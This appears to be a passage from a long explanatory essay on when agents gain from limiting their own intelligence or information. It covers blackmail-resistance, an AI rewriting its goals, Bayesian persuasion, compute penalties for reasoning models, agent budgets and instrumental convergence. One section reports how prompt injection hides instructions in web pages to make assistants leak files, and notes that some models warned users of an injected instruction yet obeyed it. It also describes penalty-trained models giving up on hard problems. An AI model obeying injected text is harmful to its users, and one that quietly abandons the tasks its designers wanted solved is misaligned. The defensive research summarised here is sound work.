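Parfit tests this policy with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and has become disposed to carry out every threat he makes. He uses this to enslave the other. The slave then changes his own disposition so that he always ignores threats, and the bomb's owner can see the change. Further threats would gain the owner nothing, so the slavery ends. But one day the owner forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he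 gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die.

Parfit concluded that it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it when the owner demanded the coconut. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that people should keep acting on a disposition if it has benefited them more than it will harm them. Parfit (2001) replied that it makes little sense to die for a disposition merely because it once saved your life.

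If Parfit is right, an agent that thinks clearly when threatened will see that it should give in, and a blackmailer who foresees this will make the threat. The agent then has a reason to remove its ability to reconsider. If Gauthier is right, a fully rational agent can refuse with all its abilities intact. Either way, some blackmailers may commit to a threat without realising that the agent will refuse. In the earlier example, the agent loses 10 each time this happens, so refusing every demand is better than paying only if fewer than 40 percent of blackmailers make that mistake.

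### Changing goals instead of abilities

An AI might also protect itself by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that changes its goals so that giving in to blackmail becomes very bad by its own standards, and lets potential blackmailers see the change. In the payoff example, the AI could add a penalty of 7 for paying. It would then refuse, because paying would count as a loss of 11 and refusing as a loss of 10. A blackmailer who saw this would leave the AI alone, and by its original goals the AI would be better off by 4.

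Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an AI would probably want to make such a change:

- It expects to do better by its old goals if it changes them.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can observe its goals at least partly.

An AI far more powerful than everyone else has little need to worry about blackmail, so it would probably not change its goals.

An AI that changes its goals in this way keeps all its cognition, so it still receives every message, understands the threat and can act on warnings. An agent that makes itself unreachable keeps its goals but loses the messages. Changing goals is risky because the AI will later act on the new goals even where they no longer serve the old ones. Others may also suspect that the AI has hidden a way to switch back.

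Blackmail is also hard to define precisely. Miller and colleagues ask how an AI would distinguish it from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte without being paid $3.95. An overly broad penalty could stop the AI from making ordinary purchases, or from paying an enemy to become an ally when that was worthwhile.

One form of blackmail relies on victims who take very small probabilities seriously. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger threatens enormous harm unless the victim hands over a small sum. If an AI thinks there is a 10⁻¹² chance that the stranger can cause a loss of 10¹⁵, and that paying would prevent it, refusing has an expected loss of 1,000, so the AI would pay any smaller amount. An agent that rounded such probabilities down to zero would not pay.

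Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could instead stop caring about the unlikely harms that muggers threaten. Like rounding, this could lead it to neglect real disasters that are unlikely but serious. An agent that reasoned more carefully might do better than either approach by asking whether paying would make the harm less likely, and a stranger's word gives it little reason to think so.

### The prosecutor and the judge

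A persuader who only tells the truth can still influence a rational listener by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants every verdict to be correct. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full results honestly.

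With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 in every 100, although she knows only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

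The judge makes 70 correct decisions in every 100 with this evidence, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so she would gain nothing by refusing to listen. The prosecutor gets all the benefit, but in this model persuasion can't make a rational listener worse off on average, for the same reason that free information can't in Good's theorem.

### Making a persuader reveal more

A listener might get better evidence if paying attention took some effort, because the persuader would have to make listening worthwhile. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies a persuader who doesn't know exactly how useful information is to the listener. Under certain assumptions about the listeners the persuader might face, the persuader reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

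Suppose the judge considers the effort of studying the evidence as bad as losing 5 correct verdicts per 100 cases. The original investigation gives her no benefit, so she would ignore it and acquit everyone. To get her attention, the prosecutor must reduce the number of innocent defendants who appear guilty from 30 to 25 per 100. This spares five innocent defendants and gives the judge 75 correct verdicts, but after subtracting her effort she is no better off. Dall'Ara finds the same in the simple case where the persuader knows everything about the listener, with the information worth just enough to offset the effort. The judge would benefit only if the prosecutor overestimated how much effort studying the evidence took her.

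A limit on the judge's actions can help her more. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, give the example of a professor who praises two former students equally until he learns that the hiring committee can interview only one. He then admits that one is a little stronger.

Similarly, suppose the judge may convict at most 40 defendants in every 100. If the investigation still pointed to guilt for 60, she would have to choose among them at random and would convict 20 guilty and 20 innocent people. A prosecutor who prefers convicting the guilty would do better to identify only 40, including all 30 who are guilty. The results per 100 defendants are:

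| | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's best investigation | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Judge finds attention costly | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Judge may convict at most 40 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Full information | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Su and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible states, such as guilty and innocent, a tighter limit of this kind never harms the listener. The result requires that the limit still allow the listener to act correctly if the truth comes out, and that the persuader's preferences partly agree with the listener's. With three possible states, a tighter limit can harm the listener.

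A listener can also gain by blurring what it sees. Whitmeyer (2019), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, describes an executive who must decide whether to close a branch that has a two-thirds chance of being viable. The local manager knows the truth and decides whether to buy new equipment. The manager of a failing branch gets these payoffs:

| | Branch stays open | Branch closes |
|---|---|---|
| Manager buys equipment | 2 | 0 |
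| Manager doesn't buy | 3 | 1 |

If the executive watched for purchases and closed any branch that made none, the manager of a failing branch would buy equipment to make it look viable. The executive would then learn nothing from a purchase, so she would keep every branch open and be right two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose she sees only a middle manager's report. The report is always "fine" if the branch has bought equipment, but if it hasn't, the report is "bad" only half the time. The manager of a failing branch now expects a payoff of 2 from not buying, the same as from buying, so he is willing to act honestly. The executive closes the branch when the report is "bad". She catches half the failing branches and is right five-sixths of the time.

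Whitmeyer proves that when the listener has only two possible actions and cares about the message only for what it reveals, the best way of blurring the message works as well as a binding promise about how to respond to each one. But the executive must be unable to look behind the report. Once the local manager had acted honestly, the executive would do better to check the purchase herself, and a manager who expected this would go back to buying equipment.

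Limited attention can be more useful when persuaders compete. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), a listener for whom attention takes enough effort learns from only one of two persuaders. If one withholds information while the other reveals everything, the listener can switch to the more informative one, which isn't possible with a single source. Both persuaders therefore have a reason to be open.

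### Refusing every bet

All these models assume that the listener draws the right conclusions. An agent that doesn't can lose even when it has all the facts. Suppose an agent gives a 60 percent probability to rain tomorrow and 60 percent to no rain. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and the same for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays back $1, whatever the weather.

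A money pump is a scheme that someone can use to drain money from an agent repeatedly. Bostrom noted that the agent can avoid this by refusing all bets instead of repairing its beliefs.

How well refusing bets protects an agent depends on what it counts as a bet. Buying insurance, hiring a supplier and planting a crop all involve uncertain payoffs. If the agent turns down ten honest opportunities worth 5 cents each to avoid one bookmaker who would take 20 cents, it ends up 30 cents worse off. It could instead refuse only bets that someone else has designed, or check each set of bets for a guaranteed loss, but separating good bets from bad ones more precisely takes more reasoning.

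A policy against betting therefore gives an agent a reason to leave a fault unrepaired, but no reason to create one or give up a working ability.

### Do more capable language models resist hidden instructions?

A language model working as an assistant receives its user's request as text, just like the emails or web pages it reads, so it may mistake an instruction in a web page for one from the user. Attackers exploit this in practice through prompt injection, in which they plant such an instruction, for instance to make the assistant send private files to a stranger.

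More capable models are sometimes easier to attack through prompt injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models from Meta that had no special defences. The model that was best at following instructions was the most vulnerable on every benchmark, plausibly because the attack relies on that same skill. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank documents by relevance and found that larger ones tended to be easier to manipulate. There were exceptions. In one test, an attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time against a Qwen-3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more often than against any larger Qwen-3 model.

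In other tests, stronger models resisted attacks better. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) ran 5,200 tests with instructions hidden in web pages. When the models read the pages as plain text, the attacks worked 8.0 percent of the time on small models and 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the time on the other groups. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) found that GPT-4, already an old model by then, resisted attacks better than smaller open models. It attributed this more to safety training than to size, but it compared too few models to separate the two reliably.

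*INFUSE* (2026) evaluated 19 models and found that attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average, as judged by another language model. The rate was 26.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for GPT-5-Nano, a small version of GPT-5. A company that wanted only to resist these attacks might choose GPT-5-Nano, but robustness can also improve without a return to a smaller model, as it did with GPT-5.4.

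*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) provides more evidence that size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is to attack. Among Qwen-2.5 models that did well on ordinary tasks, the success rate of attacks rose to 47.0 percent at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5 percent at 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did equally well on those tasks, but attacks on it succeeded only 27.1 percent of the time. Differences in training could explain this gap. *Meta-SecAlign* also suggests that training is the better remedy, because teaching the three Llama models to resist injections made attacks on all of them less successful.

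Longer reasoning seems to protect models from attack in some conditions. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that giving the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models more time to reason made many kinds of attack less successful, with some exceptions. Later that year, Tong Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning can make a model less robust if attackers have access to its intermediate steps, because each additional step gives them another opportunity to attack.

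*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that some models warned their users about a hidden instruction and then followed it anyway, so detecting an attack isn't always enough to stop it. The paper also found that cutting information can make attacks more successful. Reducing a web page to plain text removes formatting that could show the model that the instruction was hidden from human readers. Models given fuller versions of the page obeyed the instruction less, but often only because the page was too long for them to process, which also kept them from doing their task.

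### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Designers can limit what one part of an AI system reads without making any model less capable. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay this month's rent, and the landlord has emailed the amount. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the email, gets the amount from a second model, and pays it to the landlord's saved account. The second model reads the email but can't send money or take any other action. If the email contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, the planning model never receives it, and the program still pays the landlord.

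CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, works this way. It also tracks where each piece of data came from so it can block a payment or message that would break a security rule. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI assistants, CaMeL completed 77 percent with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84 percent.

The planning model resembles Schelling's negotiators, who can consider only cheese and cars. It has trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks". An attacker could still trick the second model into reporting a higher rent, unless the program checks the amount against a limit.

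Whether this protection is worth losing 7 tasks in every 100 depends on how common and harmful the attacks are. Suppose 1 percent of tasks involve a hidden instruction and a fifth of those attacks succeed against an undefended system. One task in 500 then goes wrong. Isolating the planner is worthwhile only if such a failure does more than 35 times as much harm as a completed task does good. A failure could easily be that harmful if the assistant has access to a bank account, but probably not if it only recommends films.

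### Blocking threats but not warnings

A filter that blocks everything from outsiders also blocks useful messages. Suppose the agent in the blackmail example faces one potential blackmailer a year and has a 5 percent chance each year of receiving a warning that would save it 100. If it reads everything, it loses 4 a year to the blackmailer. If it reads nothing, it avoids the blackmail but loses an average of 5 a year by missing warnings.

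The agent could instead use a screener that lets through 90 percent of warnings and 10 percent of threats. A blackmailer who knows these rates won't make a threat, because blackmail is worthwhile only if the threat has more than a 20 percent chance of getting through. The agent's average loss falls to 0.5, which comes from the warnings that the screener wrongly blocks.

The screener needs considerable intelligence to do this, because a blackmailer will try to make a threat look like a warning. By Parfit's definition, carrying out a threat would also hurt the speaker, while carrying out a warning would not. The screener must also be unable to give the blackmailer what it demands, or the blackmailer will threaten the screener instead. An agent protected this way may end up with more cognition overall, arranged so that the part that could give in never receives the demand.

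## What do AI systems do when computation and information have a price?

AI systems learn to use much less computation when their training penalises it, usually with little loss of accuracy. Agents that are only given a list of prices and a budget have done worse in recent tests. They often buy unnecessary information or stop before buying what they need. Extra reasoning can also make answers less accurate, in which case a system would do better to stop even if computation were free.

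Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token takes computation. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that standard training gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model took 50 tokens or 2,000 to reach it, so the model has no incentive to be brief.

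### Training with a compute penalty

A compute penalty lowers a system's reward as it uses more computation. In the simplest version, a model receives

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − price × number of tokens

Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of being right if it answers now, and 1,000 more tokens would raise this to 82 percent. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.00003, the extra reasoning adds 0.02 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.03, so the model should stop. It should continue if the penalty is below 0.00002 per token, or if 1,000 more tokens would raise its chance of being right from 30 to 45 percent.

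Metareasoning involves the same comparison, but here the model doesn't have to estimate the value of each step. During training, it answers each problem several times, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If stopping early tends to get a higher reward on a certain kind of problem, the model learns to stop early on those problems.

In 2016, before reasoning models, the computer scientist Alex Graves described adaptive computation time, a method that lets a neural network learn how many steps to compute before each output. Its training objective penalized extra steps.

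### Shorter reasoning on mathematics problems

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used about 3,200 mathematics problems to train two small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A wrong answer earned nothing. A correct one earned

1 − α × *f*(length)

where α sets the strength of the penalty, and *f* rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer compared with the model's other correct answers to the same problem. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. Moving from the shorter answer to the longer one is therefore worthwhile only if it makes a correct answer about 11 percent more likely, for instance 89 percent instead of 80.

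With α at 0.1, the larger model used about 2,800 reasoning tokens instead of 4,000 on a standard set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, an α of 0.2 cut its reasoning from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and its accuracy by 2 points, which is less than one of the 30 questions. On grade-school problems, the model used about half as many tokens as before and was about as accurate.

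The penalty reduced token use by the largest percentage where long reasoning was least useful. Compared with the same training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 cut token use by 77 percent on grade-school problems but only 22 percent on AIME. The strongest penalty, an α of 0.4, lowered accuracy more than the others. Arora and Zanette suspect that the answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

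Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow an instruction about how long to think. Its reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens subtracted 0.3. This formula penalises thinking too little as much as thinking too much. Across several mathematics tests, the model did about 1 percent worse than the same model trained without length control. Most of the difference was on AIME, where the unrestricted model could write very long solutions. A second version treated the target as a maximum. It matched the unrestricted model's accuracy, and sometimes used half as many tokens as the first version.

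The South Korean company Naver has used both of these penalties. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), its engineers trained a model with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *ORION* (2025) objects that such budgets often make models reason too little on hard problems and too much on easy ones. A maximum solves only the second problem, because it lets the model stop early on an easy question but not exceed a low limit on a hard one.

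Other training methods have shortened output more. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) penalized length simply by cutting off answers that ran past a limit. They reduced output by more than 70 percent, with higher accuracy than earlier methods for shortening answers. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor training technique, not to the simplicity of the penalty. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi et al. (2025) shortened the output of the same two DeepSeek models by 50 to 80 percent while maintaining accuracy.

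### When the penalty is too high

A strong penalty can teach a model to give up on hard problems. *PACE* (2026) shows why, for a reward like the simple one above. Suppose the price is 0.0001 per token and a problem takes at least 12,000 tokens to solve. A correct answer earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while an immediate wrong answer earns about zero. The model will learn to give the wrong answer unless

price < 1 / (tokens needed to solve the problem)

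which here means a price below about 0.00008. But at that price, a model that wastes 200 tokens on an easy problem loses less than 0.02. A single price therefore tends to be too high for hard problems or too low for easy ones.

The model is right to give up if 12,000 tokens really use more resources than the answer is worth. But if the designer penalized computation only to shorten easy answers, the model has learned to neglect problems that the designer wanted it to solve.

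*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty on problems the model seldom solves. In a simple version of its formula, the penalty is nine times as large for a problem the model solves in nine out of ten attempts as for a problem it solves in one out of ten. A token takes about the same computation in both cases, so the formula in effect assigns a higher value to correct answers to hard problems.

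Another approach is to discount the reward, which *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* interprets as a small penalty per token. If each token multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.9999, a correct 12,000-token solution still earns 0.30. The reward for a correct answer stays positive, so solving the problem always earns more than giving up.

Designers must also decide whether to penalise the length of wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem if it uses 6,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. If the penalty applies to all answers, the expected reward for trying is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If it applies only to correct answers, as in the formula that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, the expected reward is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. The second rule keeps the model trying, but it does not penalise failed attempts,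 even though they use as much computation as successful ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites earlier experiments in which limiting the penalty to correct answers made training more stable.

Training with a length penalty can fail even when the penalty is small relative to the reward for a correct answer. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a correct answer was worth up to five times as much as the largest possible length penalty, so a model with more than a 20 percent chance of being right would have earned more by reasoning to the limit than by giving no answer. Yet training produced ever shorter answers until accuracy fell to zero. Because the reward didn't favour this outcome, it is evidence of unstable training rather than of a benefit from thinking less. Training stayed stable when the model had to solve several problems within one fixed token limit, with no penalty for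 tokens below it.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which some models do worse when they reason for longer. One task mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent.

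In these tests, the researchers varied how long they asked the model to think. They also let models choose their own length, then compared shorter and longer answers to the same question. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own length on questions with five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer thinking reduces accuracy, because a model may write more when it is already confused. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the length.

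The effect also depended on the model. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the counting questions and sometimes did better with more reasoning. But it did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. One prompt described a room in which two people probably shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on such questions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

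Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. The longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less it relied on study time, the best predictor, and the more it relied on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely prevented this. Without them, the model resembled a learner who has seen too few cases to judge which cues matter.

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not harm models' performance on standard arithmetic tests. They had looked for tasks on which models would fail, so their results don't show how common such harm is.

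Some later models still do worse when given irrelevant or misleading material. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions with such material added. Gemini's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with the most misleading material. When such material was present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models could ignore distracting instructions in a reference text. Explicit reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this and helped only larger models.

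On other tasks, newer models benefit greatly from more computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on difficult tests of mathematics, programming, medicine and cybersecurity. Scores rose substantially on several of these tests, and newer models usually scored higher with large token budgets. Claude Opus 4 was in this study too, so the same model can need more reasoning on one task and less on another.

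McFadyen and colleagues' method could hide some of the harm that Gema and colleagues found. In half of the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first correct one, so further reasoning could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that stopping at a moderate budget could save much computation with comparable accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps most when it produces different lines of reasoning and the system has a reliable way to choose between them. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025, so it is uncertain how far the newest models still have this weakness.

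Good's theorem doesn't apply to these cases, because it assumes that an agent responds correctly to what it learns. If long reasoning lowers a model's chance of being right from 98 to 88 percent, the value of that reasoning is −0.10 even if the tokens are free. The model should stop early if it can recognise such questions, but fixing the reasoning would be better. Lee and colleagues partly did this by rewarding a small model for identifying the useful material in a prompt. Its average score with the most misleading material rose from 24.6 to 33.4.

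### Paying to observe

In reinforcement learning, the designer can also penalize gathering information, by making observation an action that the system can choose and reducing its reward each time it observes.

Suppose a program looks after a machine. Each look subtracts 1 from its reward. In any minute there is a 1 percent chance that a fault begins, and the program loses 2 for every minute that a fault goes unnoticed. If it looks every *n* minutes, a fault lasts *n*/2 minutes on average before the program finds it, so the average loss per minute is roughly

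1/*n* + 0.01 × *n*

The loss is lowest when *n* is 10. A program that looked every minute would lose about five times as much. If each look subtracted only 0.25, a quarter as much as before, the program should look every 5 minutes, twice as often.

By trial and error, a program can learn how long to wait between checks of a machine without knowing how often faults occur. It then doesn't know the machine's state most of the time, but it does better than if it checked constantly. As in models of rational inattention, it would be willing to monitor the machine continuously if checking carried no penalty.

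### Deleting context

A language model working on a long task usually processes its context, the record of its earlier steps, at each new step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. Over 100 steps, the model processes about 5 million tokens. If it replaces its context with a 1,000-token summary after every 20 steps, it processes about 1.1 million, plus the tokens it uses to write the summaries.

Whenever a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, McFadyen and colleagues' system replaced earlier steps with a summary the model had written. Removing memories this way let the models do more thinking overall. Runs in the main experiment could continue for as many as 30 million tokens, although some models could hold only 200,000 at once.

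A model that shortens its context may discard something it later needs. Training can reduce this risk if the model chooses what to keep and its reward depends on finishing the task, because losing an important fact will then lower the reward. A penalty on context length discourages the model from keeping everything else. A designer can also save the full record in a file, so that the model takes in less information at each step but can still look up what it deleted.

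Distracting material makes many models less accurate, so deleting irrelevant context might improve accuracy as well as save computation. But the model first has to identify what is irrelevant, which is difficult for many models. Lee and colleagues found that existing methods of managing context did not make models robust to distraction.

### Can agents manage a budget?

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, gave AI agents 304 tasks with a stated budget and a price for each action. A search of local documents took 18 units, a web search 70 and a deep research tool 260. Some tasks needed the research tool, while in others an inexpensive search was enough. The researchers then varied the budget, with these results:

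| Agent and task | Tight budget | Medium budget | Loose budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 bought deep research when it was necessary | 0% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro bought deep research when it was unnecessary | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5.4 could not buy what it needed on the tight budget, but it could on the other two budgets. It used no tools in most runs, so its low spending was not a sign of good judgment. Gemini bought more as its budget grew, although it already had access to enough evidence. The main score penalised an agent for exceeding its budget but not for spending up to it, so Gemini's unnecessary purchases would not always have lowered its score.

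The tests also included a choice between a cheap language model and one that cost eight times as much. If the cheap model costs 1 unit and a correct answer is worth 50, the stronger model is worth using only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 7/50, or 14 percentage points. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 4 percent of a group of 222 tasks, 107 of which involved this choice. Some of the failures may have been sensible choices that still led to wrong answers.

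Agents that worked through a command line did better. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, completed 65 percent of the 304 tasks. But Wu and colleagues could not measure how economically these agents chose their tools, because they had no record of which priced actions the agents took.

Agents may use their budgets badly partly because they misjudge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five advanced models doing four kinds of task, including fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They replayed each run up to various points and asked the model to estimate how much more it would need to finish. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated, on every kind of task. Even after using 60 percent of the budget in runs that eventually failed, models usually still predicted that success was possible.

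Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run when the model predicted failure saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose half of an agent's runs fail, each failed run takes 10,000 tokens, and early stopping saves half of those tokens while lowering the success rate by 3 percentage points. Early stopping then saves an average of 2,500 tokens per run, which is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 83,000 tokens. For a more valuable task, it may be better to let some runs continue even when the model predicts failure.

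Training can improve these predictions. A small Qwen model correctly judged whether a task was still feasible 25.5 percent of the time before training and about 90 percent afterwards. It remained much worse at estimating how many tokens it would need. Even after further training, the actual number fell within its predicted range less than half the time.

### Recognising a simple task

An agent can also waste effort by treating a simple task as a difficult one. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) proposes that an agent estimate the size of a task, try the smallest change that might work, and look further only if a test fails. In a simulation of 121 software edits, this approach reduced total effort by 85 percent compared with reading every file first, and by 16 percent compared with a more sensible strategy. But the simulation used hand-written rules and no language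 model, so it doesn't show that real agents waste this much effort.

Yin and Feng also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, already an old model, on five edits to a real software library. They ran each edit three times under each of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Average tokens per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 98,611 | 12 of 15 |
| Ordinary instructions | 83,878 | 15 of 15 |
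| Estimate first, then expand if necessary | 80,503 | 14 of 15 |

The new approach used only 4 percent fewer tokens than ordinary instructions and failed one more time, because of a limit on how fast the researchers could use the model. On the two simplest edits, all three sets of instructions led to similar token use. Even when told to read everything, GPT-4o opened between one and four of the library's ten files on average. It therefore seems to have matched its effort to the task reasonably well without special instructions, though five tasks are too few to be sure.

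### Who sets the price?

In the training experiments, the designers chose how much reward to subtract for each token. The results show that models can be trained to earn reward with fewer tokens, but not that a model with its own goals would choose to think less. Similarly, natural selection shaped animals' brains without the animals choosing it.

An agent has its own reason to limit computation when computing uses up something it needs for its goal. Suppose an agent has $100 to spend on data and reasoning for a report. It should keep reasoning only as long as another dollar of reasoning improves the report more than another dollar of data would. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that computer systems need budgets of this kind. Operating systems already limit the resources a program can use, but they don't connect that use to the value of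 the program's goal. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

The reasoning models in these studies reduced their effort but usually kept most of their capacity. Aggarwal and Welleck's model can reason for 512 tokens or 3,600 with the same weights (its learned parameters), depending on its instructions. Arora and Zanette's models have no such control, and training changed their weights. The lower accuracy under the strongest penalty could therefore mean that the model lost some ability or stopped too soon to use it. Neither study made its models smaller, so neither saved storage, as an agent might by dropping an ability it doesn't use.

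Some of the savings came from better methods of reasoning. Yi et al. found that their training reduced repetition, excessive checking and the exploration of too many alternatives. Aggarwal and Welleck compared their model with a system that interrupted the reasoning when it reached a limit. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their model's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher because it had learned to complete its reasoning within the limit. In Arora and Zanette's experiment, answers to the harder problems became shorter even without a length penalty. A model that finds the same solution in fewer steps has become more efficient and could use the saved computation on other problems.

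### As computation gets cheaper

A lower price for computation makes more thinking worthwhile. In the earlier example, the model should stop because 1,000 more tokens would add 0.02 to its expected reward but subtract 0.03 for their price. If the price fell tenfold, they would subtract only 0.003, and the model should continue.

When the price of tokens falls tenfold, how much longer a system should think depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each further 1,000 tokens improved its chances of success half as much as the last 1,000, it should use about 3,000 extra tokens. Another tenfold fall would raise the total to about 7,000 extra tokens. The best amount of thinking therefore grows much more slowly than the price falls, at least on problems where the gains shrink this quickly.

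Smaller models or better methods that need less computation can also lower the cost of a correct answer while the price of a token stays the same. An agent could then think less even though thinking has become more affordable.

Cheaper computation also doesn't remove every reason to stop thinking. Reasoning still takes time, which matters when an agent has a deadline. If an agent has fixed hardware and many useful tasks, thinking longer about one leaves less computation for the rest. And on questions like the one about the apple and the orange, Claude Opus 4 would do better with brief reasoning even if computation were free.

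## Do these cases undermine the claim that most agents seek more intelligence?

These cases undermine the prediction that nearly every agent will try to become more intelligent, but not the weaker claim that intelligence is useful for nearly every goal. Mathematical work on instrumental convergence doesn't show how often the exceptions matter, because its best-known models describe agents that already choose perfectly and think without effort. The case for exceptions seems weakest for an agent that has open-ended goals and could outgrow all its rivals.

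### Useful, worth its cost, or likely to be pursued?

The claim that agents converge on intelligence could mean any of these things:

- More intelligence would help with most goals if nothing else changed.
- More intelligence would help with most goals even after subtracting its costs.
- Most agents will in fact try to become more intelligent.

Bostrom predicts that many agents will pursue certain means because those means are useful. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Great wealth would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that agents usually have several goals. Someone who could use more money may still refuse to rob a bank because they also care about other people and the law. The prediction is still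 common. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that if AIs can improve themselves, "they probably will", because being smarter helps with any goal.

Agents that stop thinking early or drop an idle ability would still welcome more intelligence if it had no drawbacks. These cases are evidence only against the claim that the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks, and against predictions that rely on that claim. The same is true of the blindfolded driver in Chicken and the uninformed manager in Osborne's game, who gain only because someone else reacts to their ignorance.

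A few cases count against even the claim that intelligence helps when nothing else changes. A reader who wants a novel to surprise them is worse off learning the ending in advance, but few goals are like that. Ann, who might overreact to a coin toss, can be worse off after seeing free evidence. But a better reasoner would overreact less often, so although Ann has a reason to avoid some information, she also has a reason to want more intelligence.

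### An agent that gathers resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe a universe divided into regions. What an agent can do in each region depends on the resources it allocates there. The agent cares about how some regions end up and may be indifferent to others. Suppose it can get more resources out of a region than it puts in, and can use the surplus to achieve something better elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region, unless the agent cares more about the region than about what it would gain elsewhere.

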